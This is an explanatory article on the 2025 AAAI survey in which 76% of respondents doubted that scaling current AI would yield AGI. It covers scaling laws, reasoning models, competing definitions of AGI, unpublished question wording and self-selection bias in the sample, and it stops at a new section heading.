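# The 2025 AAAI survey on whether scaling current AI will produce AGI

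## What is the AAAI report, and what does "scaling" mean in it?

*AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* is a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. It includes a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, while keeping the method largely the same. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

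The best-known AI systems of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude, ran on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) observed that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. The survey was news because most respondents doubted the premise behind this spending, that scaling current AI would produce AGI.

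### How AAAI made the report

AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979 and based in Washington, DC. It runs conferences, publishes a magazine and awards grants. One of its stated goals is to guide research planners and funders on the potential of current AI, and the report fits that goal.

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 experienced AI researchers to write the report with her. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls for the whole group, extra calls for each chapter's team and one full-day meeting in January 2025. According to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, Rossi announced the report at AAAI's 2025 conference. It has 17 chapters, each on one "theme", from AI reasoning and hardware to geopolitics. The prose is non-technical because Rossi wanted policymakers,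 funders and journalists to read it too.

Fifteen other people contributed to particular chapters. Three of them worked on the AGI chapter: Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, one of the founders of modern deep learning; Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. The affiliations of the panel and its contributors include Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Sony, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

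Most of each chapter in the report is the panel's own account of a topic, including its history, current trends and open problems. A page headed "Community Opinion" follows, which summarises how the 475 survey respondents, most of them academics, answered questions on that theme. The panel and the respondents did not always agree. In the chapter on reasoning, the panel strongly emphasises formal methods whose conclusions are guaranteed to be correct, but only 37.4% of the respondents on that theme counted guaranteed correctness among the properties that make a process "reasoning". The summary of their answers also includes the panel's opinion that this result is a sign the value of formal methods should be explained better.

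The 76% figure reflects the respondents' views, but the arguments in the AGI chapter are those of the people who wrote it. A notice at the front says the findings are the panel members' opinions and do not represent their employers. Nothing in AAAI's description of the process suggests that its members voted on the text. After publication, Rossi moderated a conversation about AGI between panel members Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell. It was the first in a series of follow-up videos and is presented in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

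### Scaling and its diminishing returns

Rossi understood scaling in the usual sense. IBM's *Beyond big models*, which interviewed her, sums up the approach as more data, bigger models and better results. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* likewise paraphrases the survey's phrase as adding computing power and data to current models.

The idea of scaling is based on measurements. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's error falls along a power law as model size, data and computing power grow. In a power law like this, each doubling of the input divides the output by the same number, however large the input already is. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to the fact that the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train small, cheap models and use them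 to predict how a very expensive one will perform.

A widely used version of the law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of that data from a published chart and found that the original curve-fitting had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

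Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Because text is partly unpredictable, no amount of scaling brings the loss below 1.8172 in this fit. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by its limited training data.

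Suppose a developer starts with one billion parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The developer then makes both the model and the dataset ten times larger, and does this three times in a row. To make each loss easier to interpret, the last column of the table converts it into the number of equally likely tokens a guesser would have to choose among to be as unsure as the model.

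| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | – | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.40 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.88 | 0.08 | 6.5 |

The computing needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so each row takes about a hundred times as much computing as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the third by only 0.08. (The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest models behind the fit had a little over 16 billion parameters.) This is what people mean by diminishing returns to scaling. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that Kaplan's result contained them from the start, because the curve that made progress predictable also showed that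 each further improvement of the same size would take more computing.

This table does not show whether scaling will produce AGI. The loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens are easy to predict. The few on which a calculation or a proof depends barely affect the average, so a small fall in loss may accompany a large gain in some ability, or no noticeable gain. The formula also does not specify at what loss, if any, a model would count as generally intelligent. The claim that generality may emerge from sufficient data, parameters and computing power is a further hypothesis, as is its denial. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* traces the claim to the success of large pretrained models.

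Scaling also requires developers to choose how much to enlarge the model and how much to enlarge the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues had advised enlarging the model much faster than the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and a quarter of the data. The corrected formula also predicts a slightly lower loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, about 1.97 compared with 1.99 for one of Gopher's. Chinchilla's advantage came from a better balance between model size and data, and whether such an improvement still counts as "scaling up current approaches" is partly a matter of taste.

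The formula also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where text runs short and the developer has to train on the same data repeatedly. The returns from extra computing then diminish faster than the table shows.

### Inference-time scaling and reasoning models

All of this concerns training. A developer can also use more computing power while the model is answering a question, which is called inference-time scaling. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting a model generate intermediate steps before it gives a final answer, and reports particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

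Using more computing to answer a question can help without any change to the model. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Twenty independent attempts will include at least one success about 88% of the time, because the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. This takes twenty times the computing of a single attempt. The gain is smaller when answers can't be checked automatically, because someone or something still has to pick the right attempt.

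Reasoning models do this kind of search within a single long answer. They are language models that work through a problem in writing before they commit to a result, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again. They are first trained to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The model writes out many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests, and a program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely and those found in failed attempts less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write longer and more careful solutions, even if no person has shown it an example.

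The method suits mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. It is harder to apply to a legal strategy or a research plan, which no program can score reliably. Researchers also disagree about how much this stage creates new abilities rather than drawing out ones already latent after the first stage.

The phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" is ambiguous about reasoning models. Read narrowly, it covers larger models and more training text, which makes reinforcement learning on worked solutions a new method. A broader reading includes reasoning models as the same neural networks with more computing behind them. The timing made the ambiguity worse, because the panel was already at work when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024.

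The AAAI report contains one hint about whether "scaling" includes reasoning models. Its reasoning chapter notes that large pretrained models offer no guarantee of correctness, and it names two lines of research that address the problem: "large reasoning models" and neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The chapter therefore seems to present reasoning models as a departure from plain scaling, or at least as a repair to it, though this is thin evidence for what several hundred respondents had in mind.

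The choice of what "scaling" means has become more important over time. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found that improvements came increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including inference-time scaling, though using more computing power for initial training still helped.

### Definitions of AGI

"AGI", the other half of the survey's phrase, is no better defined. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call AGI a highly contested topic. Among the traps that talk of AGI creates, they list an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal.

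Surveys of experts define AGI in different ways. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sets a much higher bar, requiring AGI to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about "human-level machine intelligence", a similar concept that requires machines to do all or almost all tasks that humans can currently do.

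The most detailed attempt to define AGI is *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. Bengio, who had contributed to the AAAI report's AGI chapter, is a co-author. The paper defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scores 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%. The models do well on abilities that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

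Two researchers could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. A system that outdoes the best scientists at research but retains nothing between sessions would be AGI by the research standard. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would fall short, scoring at most 90%, because long-term memory storage is one of the ten abilities. Another system might equal a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and score 100%, but it would fail the research standard if it could contribute nothing to physics that a good graduate could not.

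Some definitions of AGI leave out cognition. According to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that would bring in $100 billion for OpenAI. A company could meet that standard without improving its models if it found enough customers.

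## What did the survey ask about AGI, and what were the answers?

AAAI put its AGI results on one page, at the end of the report's AGI chapter. There are four main figures:

| Subject | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Scaling | 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI |
| Priorities | 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile first; 23% put the direct pursuit of AGI first |
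| Ownership | 82% thought the public should own AGI if private organisations develop it |
| A halt | 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist |

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results on scaling and priorities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the other two results. AAAI's page also describes the scaling result as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient for general intelligence.

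The scaling result is the only one about what AI methods can achieve. The other three are about what respondents wanted, which is compatible with any view of scaling. A researcher who expected scaling to produce AGI within a few years might put risks and benefits first for that reason. The two shares on priorities add up to 100%, so respondents probably had to choose between them. Few people would choose AI with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, so the 77% is less surprising than it looks.

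AAAI did not publish how many of the 77% who put risks and benefits first were also among the 76% who doubted scaling. If the same group answered both questions, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 53% to 76%.

On ownership, The Decoder describes the 82% as wanting public control of privately developed AGI. This is a weaker demand than public ownership, because a government can control a company's system through licences and inspections without owning it. On a halt, RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the 70% majority as people who either did not support one or thought it unenforceable. If so, some of them may have liked the idea but not believed it could work. Others may have seen little need for a halt because they thought AGI was a long way off.

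AAAI's summary concludes that the responses show a "cautious yet forward-moving approach". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the phrase, which fairly describes the answers on priorities and a halt. The scaling result is not evidence for or against that description, because it reflects whether respondents think a method will work, not how fast they want to go.

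### What AAAI did not publish

The report does not include the questionnaire, and AAAI does not appear to have published it elsewhere. The exact wording of the question about scaling is therefore unknown, apart from the words AAAI put in quotation marks. The full list of possible answers, the split between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and any definition of AGI that respondents saw are also unknown.

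Other chapters give details about their survey questions that the AGI page does not give for scaling. The chapter on embodied AI, which acts through a body such as a robot's, lists five questions with their results. In one, 43% agreed and 32% strongly agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. The chapter on reasoning mentions a seven-point scale of importance and explains that "very important" means a 6 or a 7.

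Without separate figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", we can't tell how strongly the 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI. If 60% of respondents had answered "very unlikely" and 16% "unlikely", most would have firmly rejected the idea, but with the numbers reversed, most would have had only moderate doubts.

The remaining 24% are just as hard to interpret, because they may not all have expected scaling to work. They all did if the only other answers were "likely" and "very likely". But many questionnaires also include a neutral answer or "don't know", and if this one did, the optimists could be a much smaller group.

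Rossi told IBM that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of the ELLIS Alicante research foundation in Spain, defines AGI in the foundation's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) as matching the competence and complexity of human intelligence, "including concepts as difficult as self-awareness". She doubts that anyone will necessarily achieve it. A respondent with this definition could expect scaled-up models to outperform people at every kind of office work and still answer "very unlikely".

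Someone who accepts a lower standard for AGI, such as Alan Turing's test, could conclude that scaling has already succeeded. In 1950 Turing, a computer scientist, proposed asking whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego writes that a future in which machines can do this "is here", in an article about four of the university's academics who debated the question in *Nature*.

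AGI has no agreed definition, but AAAI could have chosen one and printed it beside the question. All respondents would then have been answering the same question, even those who disliked the definition.

### Four readings of "current AI approaches"

The phrase "current AI approaches" has at least four reasonable meanings. It could mean larger LLMs alone, or LLMs together with the methods behind reasoning models. It could also mean deep learning in general, which covers every existing kind of neural network with many layers, whether or not it handles language. The broadest meaning is all existing AI methods, including symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, logic and search.

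Imagine a researcher who thinks AGI needs two abilities that a model can't get from predicting text. One is working through long problems, which she thinks reinforcement learning can provide. The other is learning lastingly from experience. She doubts that LLMs will ever do this well, but expects that some other existing kind of neural network could if it were large enough. She also thinks that symbolic methods could make up for any remaining weakness in logic. Her answer to AAAI's question would depend on what she took the phrase to mean:

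| "Current AI approaches" means | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger LLMs | Very unlikely | Predicting text provides neither ability |
| LLMs with reinforcement learning and inference-time scaling | Unlikely | These models can work through long problems but do not learn lastingly from experience |
| Deep learning in general | Likely | Another kind of neural network could learn from experience |
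| All existing AI methods | Very likely | Symbolic methods could repair any weakness in logic |

Her beliefs about AI are the same in every row. A colleague who shares them could have ticked a different box by reading the phrase differently.

Some well-known researchers' answers could depend on what the phrase means. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune reported. If the phrase means LLMs, his answer is clearly "unlikely". But he does not oppose neural networks, and according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, he has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. He might well have given a more hopeful answer about deep learning in general.

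Rossi told IBM that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from combining neural networks with structured reasoning, not from deep learning alone. For her, the important step is from deep learning to all existing methods. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta sees little to gain from that step. His 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" argued that systems built on human insights have repeatedly lost to systems that rely on search, learning and a great deal of computing power. He told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic, hand-crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake".

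These meanings can overlap. Scientific American describes a project called Program-Aided Language, in which an LLM translates a task into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the LLM turns the result back into ordinary language. This combines a neural network with a symbolic system, so one respondent might regard it as an LLM using a tool, and another as a neuro-symbolic system of the kind that critics of scaling recommend.

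New combinations of existing methods raise a similar problem. Neuro-symbolic AI is in some sense "current", since the chess program Stockfish already pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the approach's best-known advocates, told *Nature* that researchers have explored only "a tiny bit" of what it could include. If someone built AGI in 2030 by combining two methods from 2024 in a new way, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether current approaches had been enough.

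The 76% supports a limited conclusion whichever meaning respondents had in mind. Each row of the table includes all the methods in the row above it, and adding methods can't make success less likely. Anyone who answered "unlikely" with a broad meaning in mind should therefore be at least as doubtful about larger LLMs alone. So if AAAI had asked only about larger LLMs, at least 76% should have expressed doubt, and if it had asked about all existing methods together, at most 76% should have. This assumes that respondents were consistent and would have kept the same definition of AGI. The published figures are not enough to work out how much lower the second share would have been.

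The result is therefore strongest as evidence of doubt that LLMs alone will produce AGI, which is how Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it. It is weaker evidence that the field needs a fundamentally new idea. AAAI's interpretation refers to "current machine learning paradigms", which is closest to deep learning in general, as is IBM's summary that deep learning alone isn't enough. But AAAI wrote its interpretation after the answers came in, so it can't show what respondents were thinking when they answered.

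AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence, which offers a partial check on how respondents read "current AI approaches". Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no, and RTInsights puts the figure at 84%. If everyone had taken the phrase to mean neural networks, those who thought neural networks insufficient should also have doubted that scaling them up would work. At least 84% should then have doubted scaling, but only 76% did.

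Some respondents may have counted symbolic methods among the current approaches, which would explain the gap of eight percentage points. Respondents also chose which themes to answer, so different groups may have answered the two questions. A neutral option on one question but not the other could also explain the gap.

In a related question, covered in the reasoning chapter, AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, and the other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. It isn't clear what it would mean for a system to be half symbolic, since there is no agreed way to measure this. Still, the answers suggest that many respondents thought the LLMs of the time were missing something important, namely symbolic techniques.

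### The missing date and probability

AAAI asked whether scaling current AI would be enough to produce AGI, without specifying a date. Many other surveys of AI researchers focus on dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys about "high-level machine intelligence", a concept close to AGI. In 2022 the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. AAAI's 76% figure doesn't imply a similar date, because someone who doubts scaling may expect a new method to produce AGI soon, or not for a century.

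The published wording also doesn't specify how much scaling respondents should imagine. Ten times the computing power of 2025 is very different from a million times, which might take decades to build. Some respondents may have considered what companies could afford in the next few years, and others what would be possible in principle.

AAAI also did not report numerical probabilities. One person may call an event "unlikely" at 40% and another at 5%. Both answers would count equally toward the 76%, though the difference matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI.

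O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. They argue that asking for predictions and probabilities hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They count the AAAI survey among those that instead ask scientists to reflect on their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust the numbers they give.

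"Unlikely" is also a prediction, but a vaguer one than a number. Combining "unlikely" with "very unlikely" also hides differences of opinion, probably more than a set of numerical answers would. The question's wording affects both kinds of answer. According to the same review of forecasting methods, experts' answers about AI change substantially when surveys frame their questions differently, which is a good reason to want the full text of AAAI's question.

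### A more precise question from 2022

An earlier survey asked about scaling with fewer gaps. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues collected opinions on controversies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They called the survey the NLP Community Metasurvey because it also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers.

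One statement on scaling had respondents judge whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". They were to assume the computing power and data "that could come to exist this century". The statement did not list which techniques counted as established.

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral answer and told people to choose a "weak" answer even if they leaned only slightly. Anyone who could not judge could instead call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little about it, or decline to answer. The published percentages exclude these people, so everyone counted either agreed or disagreed, at least weakly.

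Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and Michael and colleagues based their results on this group. They calculated that 6,323 people met this condition, so they had answers from about 5% of the people they wanted to study. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter, and the team warned that this had probably skewed the results.

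Only 17% of the NLP researchers who took a side agreed with the statement about scaling. When respondents guessed how many would agree, by choosing one of five ranges such as 40–60%, their guesses averaged 47%. This was the largest gap between guessed and actual agreement in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggested that the public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the research community thought.

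The 83% in 2022 and the 76% in 2025 don't show that doubt about scaling declined, because the two surveys asked different people about different goals. "Any important problem" is also a demanding standard, since a researcher who expected scaling to solve all but one important problem would have to disagree.

The methods had also changed. In mid-2022 the prominent examples of scaling were GPT-3 and PaLM, large language models from OpenAI and Google. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and the first widely known reasoning model was more than two years away. "Existing" in 2022 and "current" in 2025 therefore referred to different techniques. Needing a technique invented between the surveys would have counted against scaling in the first, but could count as part of scaling in the second. Large majorities could be right each time to doubt that the methods of the day were enough, while AI kept advancing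 through new methods.

In the 2022 survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling, at least about 40% must have thought that scaling was real progress but would not be enough by itself. Many of AAAI's respondents may have thought the same, though its published results don't show how many.

Respondents who doubted that scaling current AI would produce AGI did not agree on what was missing. About half of all respondents (51%) thought that some important problems would require strong "inductive biases" designed by experts, meaning built-in assumptions that guide what a system learns. The survey gave symbolic systems as one example. At least 32% of respondents must therefore have doubted scaling without thinking that such expert-designed biases were necessary.

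Michael and colleagues did not define AGI either, but they explained that any definition would have annoyed some respondents. They told respondents to use whichever definition they thought the field should adopt, and did the same for "understand" when asking whether language models could understand language. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, yet only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed. Researchers will evidently answer a question about a disputed term even when they are unhappy that it is undefined, so the answers to AAAI's question about AGI are not evidence that its respondents agreed on what AGI was.

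## Who answered, and how far can the result be generalised?

According to the AAAI report, 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe.

Smith calls the respondents "475 AI researchers", which is nearly right, since the vast majority listed AI as one of their primary fields. Respondents also mentioned other fields, including neuroscience, medicine, philosophy and economics.

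Some critics of the survey argue that optimists about AGI tend to leave universities for companies. If so, a mostly academic sample will make the field look more doubtful than it is. AAAI does not appear to have published the scaling result by employer, but a rough calculation can show how large the effect could be. If corporate researchers made up 19% of those who answered the question, and only half of them doubted scaling, then about 82% of the other respondents must have doubted it to produce the overall figure of 76%. At the same rates, a field where half of all researchers worked for companies would have 66% doubting scaling, still a clear majority.

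However, the calculation groups all corporate researchers together. The report does not specify how many of the 90 or so worked at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the largest models. Very few may have, and their views could differ sharply from those of researchers at other companies.

### Recruitment and dates

Rossi credits AAAI's office staff with preparing and delivering the survey. AAAI does not appear to have published how the staff delivered the survey, when it opened and closed, how many people were invited, or what share of them responded.

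It is unclear whether only AAAI members could take part. Rossi writes that the panel wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", which could include non-members who attend its conferences. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, describe the survey as gathering data from AAAI's members. They may have known who was eligible, since they ran a parallel study of where AI research might go next and Rossi took part in one of their discussions. Scientific American also reports that AAAI asked its members.

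Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that AAAI surveyed people beyond the panel because she wanted the report to include "as much of the community as possible", not just a small group of experts. That aim suggests a broad invitation, not a random sample, though she did not describe how AAAI recruited people.

The 475 respondents are a small part of the AI community. AAAI's 2026 conference in Singapore drew 10,000 people, and if the survey reached that many, fewer than one in twenty responded.

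The survey's dates are also unclear. It took place between summer 2024, when the panel started work, and early March 2025, by which time Rossi had announced the report. Scientific American places it in 2025, but its journalist may have gone by the report's publication date. The chapters don't settle the matter, since the one on AI agents refers to late 2024 as the time of writing, while the one on factuality cites a web page that its author consulted on 8 February 2025.

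Respondents would have had different systems in mind when they read "current AI approaches", depending on when they answered. Someone who answered in August 2024 had not yet seen OpenAI's reasoning model o1. By February 2025, respondents could have seen o1 and also read how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, in a paper that the AAAI report's reasoning chapter cites.

### Respondents chose their themes

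Respondents chose which themes to answer, so each chapter's percentages describe a different group. Slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those on the gap between the perception and the reality of AI, and 31% answered those on embodied AI.

The report does not state what share of the sample answered the questions on AI agents or on ethics and safety, but its percentages are precise enough to work out both. On agents, 68.86% of respondents saw potential for LLMs in collaborative problem-solving, and 59.88% saw a mismatch between LLMs' general knowledge and the needs of particular systems. These percentages fit 115 and 100 people out of 167, so about 35% of the whole sample would have answered. The same method gives 160 people, or about 34%, for ethics and safety.

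It is unclear how many people answered the questions about AGI. If that theme was about as popular as most of the others, the 76% is a share of roughly a third of the sample.

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and this may have skewed the result for embodied AI. About 147 of the 475 respondents chose that theme, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. That is about 110 people, or 23% of all respondents. The roughly 328 who did not answer might have agreed at the same rate, but there is reason to doubt it, since 74% of those who answered called the theme at least somewhat relevant to their own research. Someone who builds robots is more likely than a specialist in logic both to choose the theme and to think that embodiment matters.

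The chapters on embodied AI and perception include a warning about this self-selection, but others are written less carefully. For example, the reasoning chapter describes what "the AAAI community" appears to agree on, though almost half of the respondents skipped that theme.

It is harder to guess which way self-selection biased the AGI result. Some respondents may have chosen the theme because they hope to build AGI, and others because they were tired of hearing that it was close. A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) suggests that the second motive is real. When they asked AI researchers for their greatest worry about AI, 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who did.

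People can also decline a survey because of its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who sat on the panel for AAAI's report, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take a survey by the research group AI Impacts. It included a question on the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Dietterich declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them reflected the perspective of people worried about AI doom. An optimist about AGI could have declined AAAI's survey because of its questions about hype.

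### What the missing number could hide

The table shows how the AGI result would look if the theme had drawn the same share of respondents as three other themes, and if everyone had answered. The last column gives the possible range for the share of doubters among all 475 respondents, from the share if nobody who skipped the theme doubted scaling to the share if they all did.

| Share answering on AGI | People | Doubtful (76%) | Sampling margin | Possible share of doubters among all 475 |
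|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as for embodied AI | 147 | 112 | 6.9 points | 24% to 93% |
| 36%, as for perception | 171 | 130 | 6.4 points | 27% to 91% |
| 55%, as for reasoning | 261 | 198 | 5.2 points | 42% to 87% |
| Everyone | 475 | 361 | 3.8 points | 76% |

If 171 people answered, 304 did not, and it is very unlikely that all 304 held the same opinion. For the doubters to lose their majority among all 475, at most 107 of the 304 (about 35%) could have been doubtful, compared with 76% of those who answered. Opinion would have to differ very widely between people who chose this theme and people who did not. Most of the 475 therefore probably doubted that scaling current AI will produce AGI.

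The sampling margin in the table comes from a standard formula:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 171, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. If a pollster drew many random samples of this size from a large population, about 95% of them would give a result within roughly that margin of the true share.

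The formula covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that every member of the population was equally likely to end up in the sample, whatever they thought. Self-selection breaks this assumption, and its effect follows a different rule:

$$\frac{\text{doubters who answer}}{\text{others who answer}} = \frac{\text{doubters invited}}{\text{others invited}} \times \frac{\text{doubters' response rate}}{\text{others' response rate}}$$

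If AAAI invited 10,000 people, half of whom doubted scaling, and 361 of the doubters (7.2%) and 114 of the others (2.3%) answered the question, 76% of the 475 answers would be doubtful. The formula for the sampling margin would give a range of 72% to 80% for the share of doubters among those invited, but the true share would be 50%.

Inviting more people would not correct the figure if the response rates stayed the same. With 30,000 invitations, the survey would get 1,425 answers, and 76% of them would still express doubt that scaling current AI will produce AGI. The margin of error would shrink to 2.2 points, which would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

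In this example, doubters were about 3.2 times as likely to respond as everyone else, which is a big difference for one decision. But AAAI's respondents decided both whether to take the survey and whether to choose the AGI theme, and the effects multiply. If doubters were 1.8 times as likely as everyone else to take the survey, and then 1.8 times as likely to choose the theme, an even split would become 76% doubters.

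If the true share of researchers who doubt that scaling will produce AGI were 70%, doubters would have to be only about 1.4 times as likely as others to answer to produce the survey's result. An error of several points in either direction would be unsurprising. Self-selection would have to be much stronger for the survey to show this majority if most researchers were not doubters.

### The questions about hype

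*AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on perception, lists all eight of its survey questions with their results, so readers can look more closely at how well AAAI wrote them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the chapter. Its best-known result is that 79% of respondents disagreed (47%) or strongly disagreed (32%) that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality of research and development.

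The statement doesn't specify whose perception it means or in which direction that perception is wrong. Someone who thinks the public greatly underestimates AI should also disagree with it. The chapter nevertheless concludes that respondents felt the perception was "overblown". Most respondents probably did feel that way, judging by their answers to later questions about hype, but the 79% figure alone doesn't establish it.

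The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", presupposes that a mismatch exists and does harm. The chapter reports that 90% "agreed" that research was suffering: 74% thought hype was driving the direction of research, 12% that theoretical work was losing out, and 4% that fewer students were interested in academic research. But only 79% had rejected the idea that perception matches reality. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% explained how a mismatch was hindering research without having said there was one.

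AAAI's question makes agreement the easiest answer, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of what respondents believed. To keep the question neutral, AAAI could first have asked whether public perceptions help AI research, harm it or have no effect, and then asked only those who saw harm to describe it.

The published figures also contain a mistake. The chapter reports that 59% favoured a public collection of AI predictions that the community would regularly check for accuracy, with 40% agreeing and 29% strongly agreeing, but those add up to 69%. The figures for the other proposed initiatives add up correctly, so this looks like an error in one number.

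None of this shows that the 76% is wrong. Unlike the question about the mismatch, the part of the scaling question that AAAI quoted does not assume an answer. But without the full question and the separate figures, readers can't check whether the wording was leading or whether the figures were added correctly.

The 24% who did not express doubt may not all have been optimists, because the question on scaling may have included a neutral option. AAAI offered one in at least part of the survey. In the chapter on evaluating AI systems, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed that a lack of rigour was impeding research, and 25% were neutral on a second statement.

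### A larger survey with a published method

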